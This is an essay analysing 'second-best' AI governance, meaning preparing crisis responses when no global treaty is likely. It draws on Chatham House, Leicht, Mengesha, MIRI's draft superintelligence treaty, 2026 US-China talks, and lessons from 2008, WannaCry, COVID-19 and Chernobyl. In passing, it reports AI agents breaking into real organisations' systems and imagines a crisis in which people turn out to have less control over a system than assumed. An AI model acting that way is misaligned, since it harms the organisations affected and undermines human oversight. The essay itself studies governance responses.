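# Second-best AI governance: preparing crisis responses when global agreement is out of reach

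## What does second-best governance of AI mean?

Second-best governance of AI means preparing good responses to an AI crisis because the preferred course, a binding international agreement reached beforehand, looks politically out of reach. An AI crisis is an event that AI causes or worsens, with harm so large and visible that governments have to act urgently. For example, AI failures might spread from bank to bank and freeze the financial markets. An autonomous weapon might misidentify its target and start a war. Or a failure might reveal that people had much less control over a system than everyone assumed.

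Take a government that expects no global agreement before the first such crisis. It can keep its diplomats working on the agreement anyway, in case the forecast is wrong. It can wait, and improvise on the day. Or it can put money and staff time now into things that will mostly matter later: a draft treaty, a legal power to restrict an AI system, a line to officials in a rival capital. (It can also mix these, though the people who understand both AI and diplomacy are few, and each of them can only do one job at a time.)

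The fullest case for preparing crisis responses comes from Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. They write that states and companies would ideally agree on a common solution in advance, and they call their own approach "explicitly second-best".

### The argument in premises

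Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A proactive agreement (a binding international agreement on AI reached before a crisis forces one) is unavailable.
2. A crisis may open a policy window, a period in which governments can adopt measures that were politically impossible before.
3. The window closes again soon.
4. Whatever is ready while it is open shapes what governments adopt.
5. So governments and companies should prepare now.

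Wilkinson and colleagues vary in how strongly they state the first premise. They call binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" in their introduction and write in their conclusion that comprehensive efforts appear "structurally impossible", but in between they allow that limited coordination can work in narrow domains. They attribute the difficulty to rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the wealth of private AI companies, among other things. Their argument still holds if agreement is merely unlikely, because that is already a reason to put some effort into preparing for failure, though a much weaker reason to stop seeking agreement.

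The second premise draws on two ideas from political science. John Kingdon gave "policy window" its standard meaning in the 1980s. In his account, the problems that worry people, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood change largely independently, and a window opens when they line up. People then rush to present their favourite proposals as solutions to the current problem. Thomas Birkland studied a common cause of these openings, which he called focusing events. Wilkinson and colleagues, who cite him, describe these as rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm, hold public attention, and can break down barriers that normally prevent action. They expect a crisis to leave leaders less time, weaken the actors who would otherwise block a decision, and make inaction look more harmful, though they don't expect it to make leaders wiser.

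A disaster and a window can each occur without the other, which is why the second premise includes the word "may". A change of government can open a window without a disaster. Many disasters open no window, or open one that nobody manages to use. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, treat COVID-19 as a shock that was large enough but left little lasting international machinery behind.

They argue that windows close because attention moves on, the interests that lost ground recover it, or another crisis arrives, but they give no figure for how long this takes. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the blogger gabsherm, gives examples from the US Congress that suggest a "short" window can last anywhere from a few days to more than a year. Congress passed the bank rescue of 2008 within days and the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it did not pass the law on reporting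 cyber incidents that followed the SolarWinds hack of 2020 until 2022. A government with a few days can do little except adopt a text that already exists. With a year it could write a decent one from scratch, so the case for having a draft ready is weaker.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, where gabsherm claims that proposals already written, relationships already built and people already trusted determine the content of crisis legislation "almost entirely". Three American cases are limited support for so strong a claim. In all three, as gabsherm points out, the law came out of relationships inside government. A think tank's draft may be just as finished as a ministry's and still have no one to bring it to the people writing the law.

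The fourth premise also leaves open whether the ready-made proposals that win are any good. gabsherm's own example is the PATRIOT Act, which was built mainly from existing proposals for surveillance measures that had lacked enough political will. They were adopted because they were ready, and better or worse measures would also have been adopted if they had been ready. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises have not reliably produced good governance, only governance "of some kind", and that others will impose the rules on those who come unprepared. The fifth step therefore combines two reasons to prepare, which are to get better rules for the world and to get rules that the preparing party likes better. These aims can conflict, and the premises don't establish which of them a given government is acting on.

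### Before and after

Anton Leicht's essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, published in his newsletter *Threading the Needle* in March 2025, was a forerunner of the Chatham House paper. It divides international governance into two kinds. "A priori" governance means building institutions, treaties or conditional commitments before anyone develops and deploys advanced AI. "A posteriori" governance means reacting to developments and deployments once they have become politically noteworthy. Leicht thinks the first is nearly impossible and that people working on international AI governance should largely switch to the second.

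Leicht reaches roughly the same conclusion as Wilkinson and colleagues but expects smaller results. They hope that a well-prepared response to a crisis could bring rapid, binding, international change. Leicht suspects there will be no big moment, only many small ones, each producing a narrow deal on a single problem, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors. Some issues will never get their moment. He therefore wants a stock of modest, modular proposals ready, each written in the language of the policy field it touches, so that tired leaders at a 2am crisis meeting can take one piece and leave the rest.

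His triggers also go beyond crises. He opens with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted an arms race when Britain could no longer afford to continue and the United States had little need of more ships. Incentives had shifted without a catastrophe, making possible a deal that reasonable argument had failed to produce. If opportunities for AI agreements can arise the same way, anyone who watches only for catastrophes will miss some of them.

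Leicht isn't enthusiastic about crisis diplomacy either. He points to the Treaty of Versailles, where political anger after the First World War pushed expert advice aside, with terrible results. He takes this as a reason to do the work early. It could equally be a reason to doubt how much of that work angry leaders would use, and he doesn't settle that question in his essay.

### Two aims that come apart

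"Preparing for a crisis" can mean preparing an emergency response, which is action to contain the harm while the crisis is under way. It can also mean preparing post-crisis rules, the lasting laws, agreements and institutions that governments adopt because the crisis happened. An emergency response has hours or days to work, and it has succeeded if the damage stops. Post-crisis rules can take months or years to write, and nobody can judge them until much later.

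Wilkinson and colleagues often don't distinguish between these. Their recommendations include both treaty drafts and shutdown mechanisms for AI systems, and they defend the treaty drafts partly by arguing that acting quickly limits harm during the emergency. Sometimes that will be right. A pre-agreed protocol for reporting a threat, for example, could be useful on the first morning. But a treaty that still has to be signed and ratified doesn't help with a system that is already doing damage.

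Their own example shows the gap best. In May 2017 the ransomware WannaCry (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to release them) infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. British hospitals lost access to patient data and cancelled appointments and procedures. By that evening an independent security researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Private firms and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre shared information quickly and informally.

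The emergency response went rather well, with a good deal of luck, but the rulemaking that followed was less successful. Britain reformed its own arrangements and centralised its response to cyber crises. Internationally, the attack helped to clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits, but Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that it produced "minimal international governance", because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism prepared. The engineers who contained the attack had no power to write rules for states, however skilled they were.

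A treaty also cannot substitute for crisis preparation. If a complete treaty on ransomware had existed that day, organisations would still have had to install the security update that Microsoft had released two months earlier, and hospital trusts would still have needed advice. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough.

There may even be some tension between the aims, because a response that ends the emergency the same day also removes much of the pressure for new rules. Wilkinson and colleagues don't give this as the reason so little followed WannaCry, and one case can't separate the effect of reduced pressure from that of lacking a responsible institution. Even so, a government should say which aim a given preparation serves, and not assume that money spent on one also achieves the other.

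### Better than what?

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) is mostly about emergency response. AI companies' published safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. In what Mengesha calls a "first-best setting", strong institutions would verify everyone's commitments and enforce them. Because no such institutions exist, Mengesha argues that we should judge a coordination mechanism by whether it measurably improves coordination compared with the status quo, rather than by whether it offers guarantees.

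Mengesha's own proposal shows how the test works. It is a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans in advance for how they will respond to specific events. In its minimal form, the registry doesn't force anyone to follow their plan, so it guarantees nothing, but it could still help by letting each party know more about what the others intend. Mengesha supports this with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they didn't know where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Mengesha attributes the collapse to each player's doubts about the others.

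Mengesha draws a stronger claim from this, that imperfect mechanisms now are better than perfect ones later, especially where institutions have to learn by practice. That seems right for a registry that people can revise every year, but it is much less obvious for a treaty that needs every party's consent to amend.

The test is sensible, but fairly easy to pass if applied carelessly. A proposal can improve on the status quo and still be a worse use of the year than something else the same people could have done. The comparison also has to include harm. Mengesha concedes that organisations might file plans they have no capacity or intention to carry out, and that everyone might then mistake the filing for preparation. Such a registry could leave its members worse off than having none, because before it they at least knew they had no plan. Mengesha reports no trial, so the registry has not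 yet passed the test.

Mengesha also partly disagrees with the five premises. The registry can start without a crisis, and Mengesha thinks nobody should choose to wait for focusing events to create the missing institutions. Mengesha does not see starting small, with domestic or bilateral schemes, as a compromise on global ambitions, because durable international arrangements typically begin that way.

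### The economists' second best

Economists use "second best" in a more exact sense, and the everyday phrase can suggest nearly the opposite. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) explains the idea with a chocolate cake. The ideal dessert needs the right ingredients and utensils and a working oven. If there is no chocolate, following the rest of the recipe exactly is a bad idea, and it is better to buy a cake or bake something else.

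In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted in 1973), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster turned this intuition into a theorem, whose name they took from the economist James Meade. If an optimum requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, then meeting all the others is not, in general, the best remaining option, and meeting one more of them can make things worse.

*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) models an economy with three goods, X, Y and Z, which cost the same to make and count equally towards welfare. The optimum has no taxes on any of them. If Y carries a 10 per cent tax that nobody can remove, policymakers can still leave Z untaxed, as at the optimum. But the tax on Y has driven buyers towards X and Z, and a small tax on Z sends some of them back to Y. In this model, welfare is highest with a tax on Z of about 4.6 per cent, and abolishing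 any existing tax on Z of up to 9.6 per cent makes the community worse off. If the fixed tax on Y is 100 per cent, abolishing any tax on Z of up to 61 per cent does the same.

This doesn't tell policymakers what to do instead. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that those who know too little to find the second-best setting should stick to the first-best rules. Lipsey replied that Ng's own assumptions support leaving everything as it is, and that more realistic assumptions support no general policy, not even keeping the status quo. The effect of a change depends on the circumstances, so someone has to examine them in each case.

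The writers on AI use "first best" and "second best" in the everyday sense of a preferred plan and the one that comes next if it falls through, and are not making a claim of this sort. Wilkinson and colleagues gloss "second-best" in the same paragraph as what "may be the next best option". When Leicht urges readers to accept the second best, he means that they should settle for less than they wanted. Mengesha's "first-best setting" comes closest to the economists' vocabulary but takes nothing from the theorem. None of them has tried to show that preparing for a crisis is the best remaining option once early agreement is ruled out, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that the leftover pieces of an ideal agreement would be the best option.

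## Is a proactive global agreement out of reach?

The case for second-best governance rests on the premise that a proactive agreement is unavailable, but "unavailable" could mean several things. If agreement is impossible before a crisis, a government has little reason to keep a negotiating team. If agreement is merely unlikely, the team should keep negotiating while others prepare for failure. If states can agree only on narrow matters, such as who may order an attack, the team should drop the general treaty and pursue smaller deals.

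### The barriers

In the Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues name four barriers to a global agreement, starting with the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home whenever it likes, so it has no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China, they write, cannot accept outside inspection of its models. Both hope AI will give them a strategic advantage no rival can match. Most other countries would rather secure access to the technology than restrict it.

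Their second barrier is the weakness of international institutions. The United Nations cannot overrule its members, and because it works by consensus, it tends to settle on whatever the least willing member will accept. Chesterman (2026), who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that when states discussed AI at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, "there was no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new body.

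Wilkinson and colleagues also point to companies' advantage over states. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which they estimate is less than the major companies spend in a week. Regulators mostly depend on what developers choose to show them. This makes it hard for a government to judge a model, but is much less of an obstacle to restricting one. As Chesterman notes, states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. For example, Washington decides which Nvidia chips China may buy, and Nvidia must follow the licensing rules despite its wealth.

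The last of the four obstacles to a treaty is the loss of shared facts and values. Trust in governments, the press and science has fallen, and countries no longer agree on what counts as credible evidence of danger. This is the weakest of the four obstacles, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control agreements while sharing very few values. But they agreed on what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and governments have no similar shared estimate of what advanced AI could do.

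Leicht gives three obstacles to a global agreement. He agrees that no major power gains enough from a treaty, and adds that the middle powers that might broker one lack both leverage and superior expertise. The other two concern how governments see AI.

One obstacle is that governments disagree about how much AI matters. As evidence, Leicht cites an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the middle tier and split the European Union between tiers. Leicht thinks governments that understood the stakes would have bargained and made threats, but these governments mostly did nothing.

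The other is that perceptions change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about a marginal issue. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the advisers, had little reason to trust the compromises already made, and reopened them. Leicht expects the same in any treaty talks that begin with deepfakes and end with military power. It's a good example of the mechanism, but the Act did pass, so it shows that a change of perception can badly disrupt a negotiation without killing it. (The EU also had a legislature and a fixed procedure to carry the text through, and a treaty conference would have neither.)

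### What verification would cost

Rivals will want to check each other's compliance, but both great powers would risk exposing their AI models to copying. To confirm that a company kept to agreed limits, inspectors may need access to a model's weights and training process, or to whatever institution oversees them. A trained model consists largely of its weights, an enormous set of numbers, and a rival who copies them has most of what the developer paid for.

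Leicht lists further drawbacks. Inspectors would have to track where chips go and what they are used for, which in China's case would mean looking into smuggling. Companies would wait longer to release a model and might have to disclose its size or the computing power used to build it, either of which would help competitors judge their progress. The United States probably has more valuable secrets to lose because it is ahead, while China has more to explain about where some of its chips came from.

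Leicht grants that researchers have made progress on verification methods. But a method that works in the laboratory can still fail to satisfy a government that suspects the inspectors of spying. He notes that earlier agreements on civilian technology succeeded partly because nobody had to reveal security secrets. An AI treaty would be more like a disarmament treaty. Such treaties have been notoriously difficult to enforce, and countries have usually agreed to them only in dire circumstances.

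Most of these drawbacks would remain after a crisis. A disaster might make Chinese leaders want a treaty, but it wouldn't make their models less attractive to spies. So if verification rules out agreement before a crisis, Wilkinson and colleagues need to explain why it wouldn't afterwards. They answer that a crisis makes doing nothing more politically damaging than coordinating. That seems right, but it means leaders can choose whether to accept the drawbacks of verification, and things other than a crisis can change their minds.

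### The treaty on paper

The most detailed attempt at a proactive agreement came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation whose staff think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The main obligations are these:

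- **Training.** The limits count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Members may not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² they need neither.
- **Chips.** Members locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
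- **Research.** Members ban research that advances towards superintelligence or that would undermine verification, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.
- **Enforcement.** Members control chip exports to countries outside the agreement. Against violators they can use diplomacy and sanctions, and if those fail they can act to disrupt the project.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another of that size.

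The research ban is meant to keep better algorithms from undermining the limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years the factor is 3⁴ = 81, so a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level at which monitoring starts. A few months later, anyone could train it without oversight. If the trend held, a treaty that limited computing but not research would therefore lose its effect within about five years. For the same reason, each year of delay leaves more ability within reach of small, hard-to-find collections of chips.

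Scher and colleagues argue that states would accept such an agreement because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including the country that built it, and leaders who understood this would want to stop. Neither the United States nor China could usefully stop alone; Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Together, the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or through sanctions. Leaders who doubt the danger of extinction might still sign because they fear mass unemployment or a destabilising arms race.

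The proposal would verify compliance by tracking the thousands of expensive, specialised processors that frontier training needs, because chips are easier to track than ideas. This makes verification less intrusive, but inspectors would still begin with physical access to the data centres and would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The drawbacks listed in the proposal include leaks of sensitive information and the loss of America's technological lead.

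Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Their draft is good evidence that people can specify a global agreement in detail and some evidence that states could enforce one, but very little evidence that states want one. Scher and colleagues also want the measures ready for when world leaders are "mobilized to address the situation", which is close to Wilkinson and colleagues' reason for preparing texts in advance.

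### What moved in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, some of the people building AI were asking for restraint. In his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also called for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press on, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report based on AFP. Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on September 23, the Associated Press reported.

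OpenAI went further on November 30. It proposed limits on how far AI systems should surpass human abilities, which would loosen as safety techniques improved. It also proposed thresholds that no developer should cross without demonstrating adequate safeguards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company wants developers to share these standards so that one that puts safety first does not lose out to its competitors.

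These statements weaken the argument that companies will resist any costly rule. Two of the leading developers now say they want common limits, and the problem they describe is largely that no developer wants to slow down alone. But a company's proposal cannot bind its Chinese competitors, and Nvidia and Meta disagree with it.

President Trump did not follow them. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The accord he signed with several AI companies that month was voluntary. On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC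 Meeting*. He added that the United States would not allow it.

He was nevertheless willing to talk to China. At their Washington summit in late September, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasoned that America is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both sides have a motive to keep competing. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

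The next summit, in Shenzhen, was a first test of McGuire's judgement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That would be a substantive commitment on a dangerous matter, and a little more than September produced, but the evidence for it is thin. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent first applies the rule to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations, which is a much narrower promise. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military accord. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions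 on China's remote access to advanced chips.

Other governments were more eager. During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That counts against Leicht's picture of governments that haven't noticed the technology, although raising a concern in a speech doesn't commit a government to anything. At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Mediafax, the summit itself aimed for common principles that each country could adapt to its own system, rather than a treaty or binding rules.

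There are also smaller coalitions. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security", and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If enough large markets required this, middle powers would have some of the leverage that Leicht thinks they lack. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, in which ten countries signed a declaration on November 15 about protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. China isn't among them, so the agreement is better described as cooperation within the rivalry than as a way out of it.

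### Impossible, unlikely, or only narrow?

None of this shows that a proactive global agreement is impossible. It would be impossible only if the great powers' interests conflicted so deeply that no change of leader, information or technology could reconcile them before a crisis. Most of the evidence concerns what leaders want now. Wilkinson and colleagues write that Washington "currently prefers" to shield its industry, and conclude that binding coordination appears difficult, if not impossible, "under current conditions". Trump might change his mind, or his successor might think differently after he leaves office in January 2029. Nobody knows whether the first serious AI crisis will come before or after any such change.

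Chesterman gives a more general reason for pessimism, arguing that major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. But he also cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer, as a case where states acted quickly. He thinks AI lacks even the scientific consensus that exists on climate change, where action has still been difficult.

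A comprehensive binding agreement is unlikely, and probably very unlikely while the present American government is in office. By the start of December, company leaders' warnings, a Security Council briefing and the concern of 135 leaders had not changed the American position. A few months is a short time to judge by, but it's hard to think of many stronger warnings short of a crisis.

The dealings between Washington and Beijing fit the description "possible on narrow matters", but the incident channel, the dialogue and the reported understanding on military decisions are political commitments, and neither government has announced a binding treaty on any of them. They also came after AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems that summer, so they may be early reactions to trouble more than foresight. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

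### Does saying so make it so?

Telling governments that agreement is out of reach might make it less likely. Officials may reassign their staff and funders may stop paying for treaty research, which is more or less what Leicht asks of them. A government that never wanted a treaty also gets a respectable excuse. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, criticizes a related "political pessimism", the assumption that AI's course is so inevitable that today's decisions don't matter.

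How much damage the pessimism does depends on what states want. Suppose two rivals must each choose whether to hold back or race. Each values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. If a pessimistic report lowers both states' estimates of *p* from 0.7 to 0.6, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that the report was right.

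If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing yields 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every probability. So both states race whatever they believe about each other, and the report does no harm because there was no agreement to lose.

Leicht's view is close to this version. He thinks AI safety advocates are wrong to treat governance as a coordination problem with a solution that could satisfy everyone. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would see their incentives differently, since winning a race to build something that kills the winner has little value. The two sides disagree mainly about what leaders believe, or could come to believe, about the technology.

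Trump's remarks suggest that he values the American lead for its own sake, and a research paper from London is unlikely to change his estimate of Xi. The companies look more vulnerable to the effect. OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to slow down together, and that cooperation could be lost if each concludes that the others will never slow down. Middle powers may also be vulnerable as they decide whether to put effort into Macron's scheme or Guterres's framework.

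Wilkinson and colleagues call cooperation on AI "near impossible" in one sentence and proactive governance "unlikely" in the next. Their evidence supports only "unlikely", and they could avoid much of this risk by keeping to that word.

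## Have prepared institutions done better in past crises?

Wilkinson and colleagues base much of their case for preparation on three past crises, from which they conclude that rules made after a crisis work best when institutions, experts and monitoring systems already exist. But a prepared government might have, for example, a working institution, a plan for its own staff, or a text that other governments could sign. One of these can help in a crisis where another is useless, so assessing each case requires checking exactly what was ready.

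### Finance, ransomware and a pandemic

The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 was the most successful of the three cases. When the American market in risky mortgages collapsed, more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had staff, legal powers and contacts abroad. They lent to banks, guaranteed their debts and bailed some of them out. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic diplomacy and replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board.

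New rules followed, including the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and Basel III, an international framework for how much capital banks must hold. Regulators also began scoring banks by how much damage their failure would do worldwide. A bank that scores above a set threshold automatically gets closer supervision and must hold more capital. The G20 and the Board still do this kind of work almost twenty years later.

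The response to the 2008 financial crisis is good evidence for having institutions ready, but much weaker evidence for having rules drafted in advance. Dodd-Frank became law in July 2010, nearly two years after Lehman Brothers failed, and regulators were still finishing Basel III in 2017. Bodies that existed before the crisis wrote most of the new rules after it. Those bodies had also supervised the banks that failed, so their existence didn't prevent the crisis. Developing countries had little say in the new rules.

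There was less preparation for the WannaCry attack of 2017. Wilkinson and colleagues put the cost at £92 million for Britain's National Health Service and about $8 billion worldwide. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was less than a year old, but it had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response. The government then added cyber risks to the work of its central emergency unit, among other reforms.

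The paper also states that more than 34 per cent of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, had their files encrypted. That seems to be a misreading. In *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2018), the National Audit Office, which checks British public spending, counted about that share of trusts as disrupted, but more than half of those had no infected devices. The health department had a plan for a cyber attack, but it didn't help much. The auditors found that the department had never tested the plan with local organisations, and that nobody was sure who should lead when the attack came.

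In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations had also agreed on norms for cyberspace, including one against attacking critical infrastructure. Two years later WannaCry, which governments attributed to a group linked to North Korea, shut down hospital computers anyway. States later reaffirmed the norms but left them voluntary.

COVID-19 showed that international preparation does not guarantee a coordinated response. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020, and it had an expert committee, a response plan and regular situation reports, but governments mostly set their own policies. Sweden relied on voluntary measures, China imposed strict quarantines, and New Zealand kept the virus out for a long time. Official figures record more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of deaths above the normal level range from 19.2 million to 36.3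 million.

The lasting international results were modest. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, but Wilkinson and colleagues complain that important parts are missing or non-binding, including those on fair vaccine access and preparedness funding. They blame WHO's existing weakness and inability to enforce anything, disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts, and governments that put their own vaccine supplies first.

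### Four factors

From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues draw four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance:

- **Framing.** People have to understand the event as a shared danger that calls for an exceptional response. If they see an isolated failure, they will treat it as one.
- **Legitimate authority.** Power tends to concentrate in a few hands during a crisis. If others accept this, decisions come quickly, and if they don't, the response stalls or splits.
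- **Existing pathways.** Leaders need legal mandates, forums or emergency procedures through which to act. A crisis speeds up the use of these but rarely creates them.
- **Aligned incentives.** Enough of the important actors must gain from keeping the new rules, or they will undo them once the fear has passed.

The chapter ends with a somewhat different list. The response to the financial crisis succeeded, they write, because four conditions held at once: the harm fell on all the major economies, institutions already had the capacity to respond, it was clear what had gone wrong, and authority was concentrated.

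This second list is awkward for an argument about preparation, because a government can prepare only some of it. It can decide in advance who will be in charge, and it can build a forum. It can practise explaining a technical failure to the public. But it can't arrange for an AI crisis to hurt the United States and China equally. If a good outcome really needs all four conditions, preparation will pay off only in crises that happen to have the right shape. (It might still be worth paying for, as insurance is, but the expected return is lower than the success stories suggest.)

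Wilkinson and colleagues mention the Chernobyl disaster only briefly and didn't use it as a case study, so it is a fairly good test of the conditions. It is also a better test of ready-made texts than any of their three cases, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body, published both the earlier guidelines and the later treaties.

### From guidelines to treaties after Chernobyl

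A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Sweden pressed it. On September 26, states meeting at the IAEA adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries ask for and provide emergency help.

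Both texts built on earlier work. Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions*, published in the IAEA's bulletin in 1987, that the agency had circulated model agreements on emergency assistance as early as 1967. In February 1982 its Board of Governors asked for a new expert study, which led to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). A second group, of experts from 19 states including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in May 1984 to work on notification. Its recommendations became the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

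The notification convention resembles the second set of guidelines closely:

| | Guidelines, January 1985 | Convention, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents covered | A release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Almost the same words, with "for another State" added |
| Facts to report | The facility, the nature and time of the accident, the release, weather and water conditions, protective measures, monitoring results | The same, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
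| Contacts | National contact points, available 24 hours a day | National contact points and one at the IAEA, available continuously |
| Legal force | Advice to neighbouring states making their own arrangements | Binding on every state that joins |

The conventions resemble the guidelines because they were developed from them. The preamble to the assistance convention mentions the agency's work on guidelines. In the record of the drafting meeting, included in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Austrian expert describes the political will needed to turn guidelines into conventions. The agency's staff had also prepared drafts for the meeting, which the Australian expert called "invaluable". GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by auditors working for the US Congress, adds that most members saw a need to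 make the guidelines binding.

The negotiation was fast. The Board called for it on May 21, and experts from 62 states negotiated from July 21 to August 15. The notification convention came into force on October 27, a month after adoption, because it needed the consent of only three states. Several governments had already offered to apply the conventions provisionally, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986). The assistance convention came into force in February 1987.

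It's unclear how much of this speed came from the guidelines. The American expert told the meeting that his government had proposed such conventions in 1981 and that the agency had since issued both sets of guidelines, but that until the last few months states had not been ready to adopt them. The guidelines alone had therefore not led to a treaty, but it's harder to know what the accident would have led to without them. Much of the recorded argument was about whether the duty to notify should cover nuclear weapons and weapons tests, which the guidelines hadn't settled. The United States opposed any mention of weapons until the day before the final session, when it accepted an article that lets states report other accidents if they wish. The list of facts to report seems to have caused much less trouble. This is roughly what one would expect if the earlier work had saved time, though a capable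 group could probably have written such a list in a week.

The guidelines also passed on a weakness. Experts from Luxembourg, Portugal and Canada complained that "radiological safety significance" was not properly defined. The Dutch expert noted that the state where the accident happened would be the first to judge whether it was significant and whether others were at risk. In April 1986 that state had been the Soviet Union. The 1985 guidelines also had a more practical rule that a country would warn a neighbour whenever a plant's emergency planning zone crossed the border. But Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign country, so this rule wouldn't have required a warning either.

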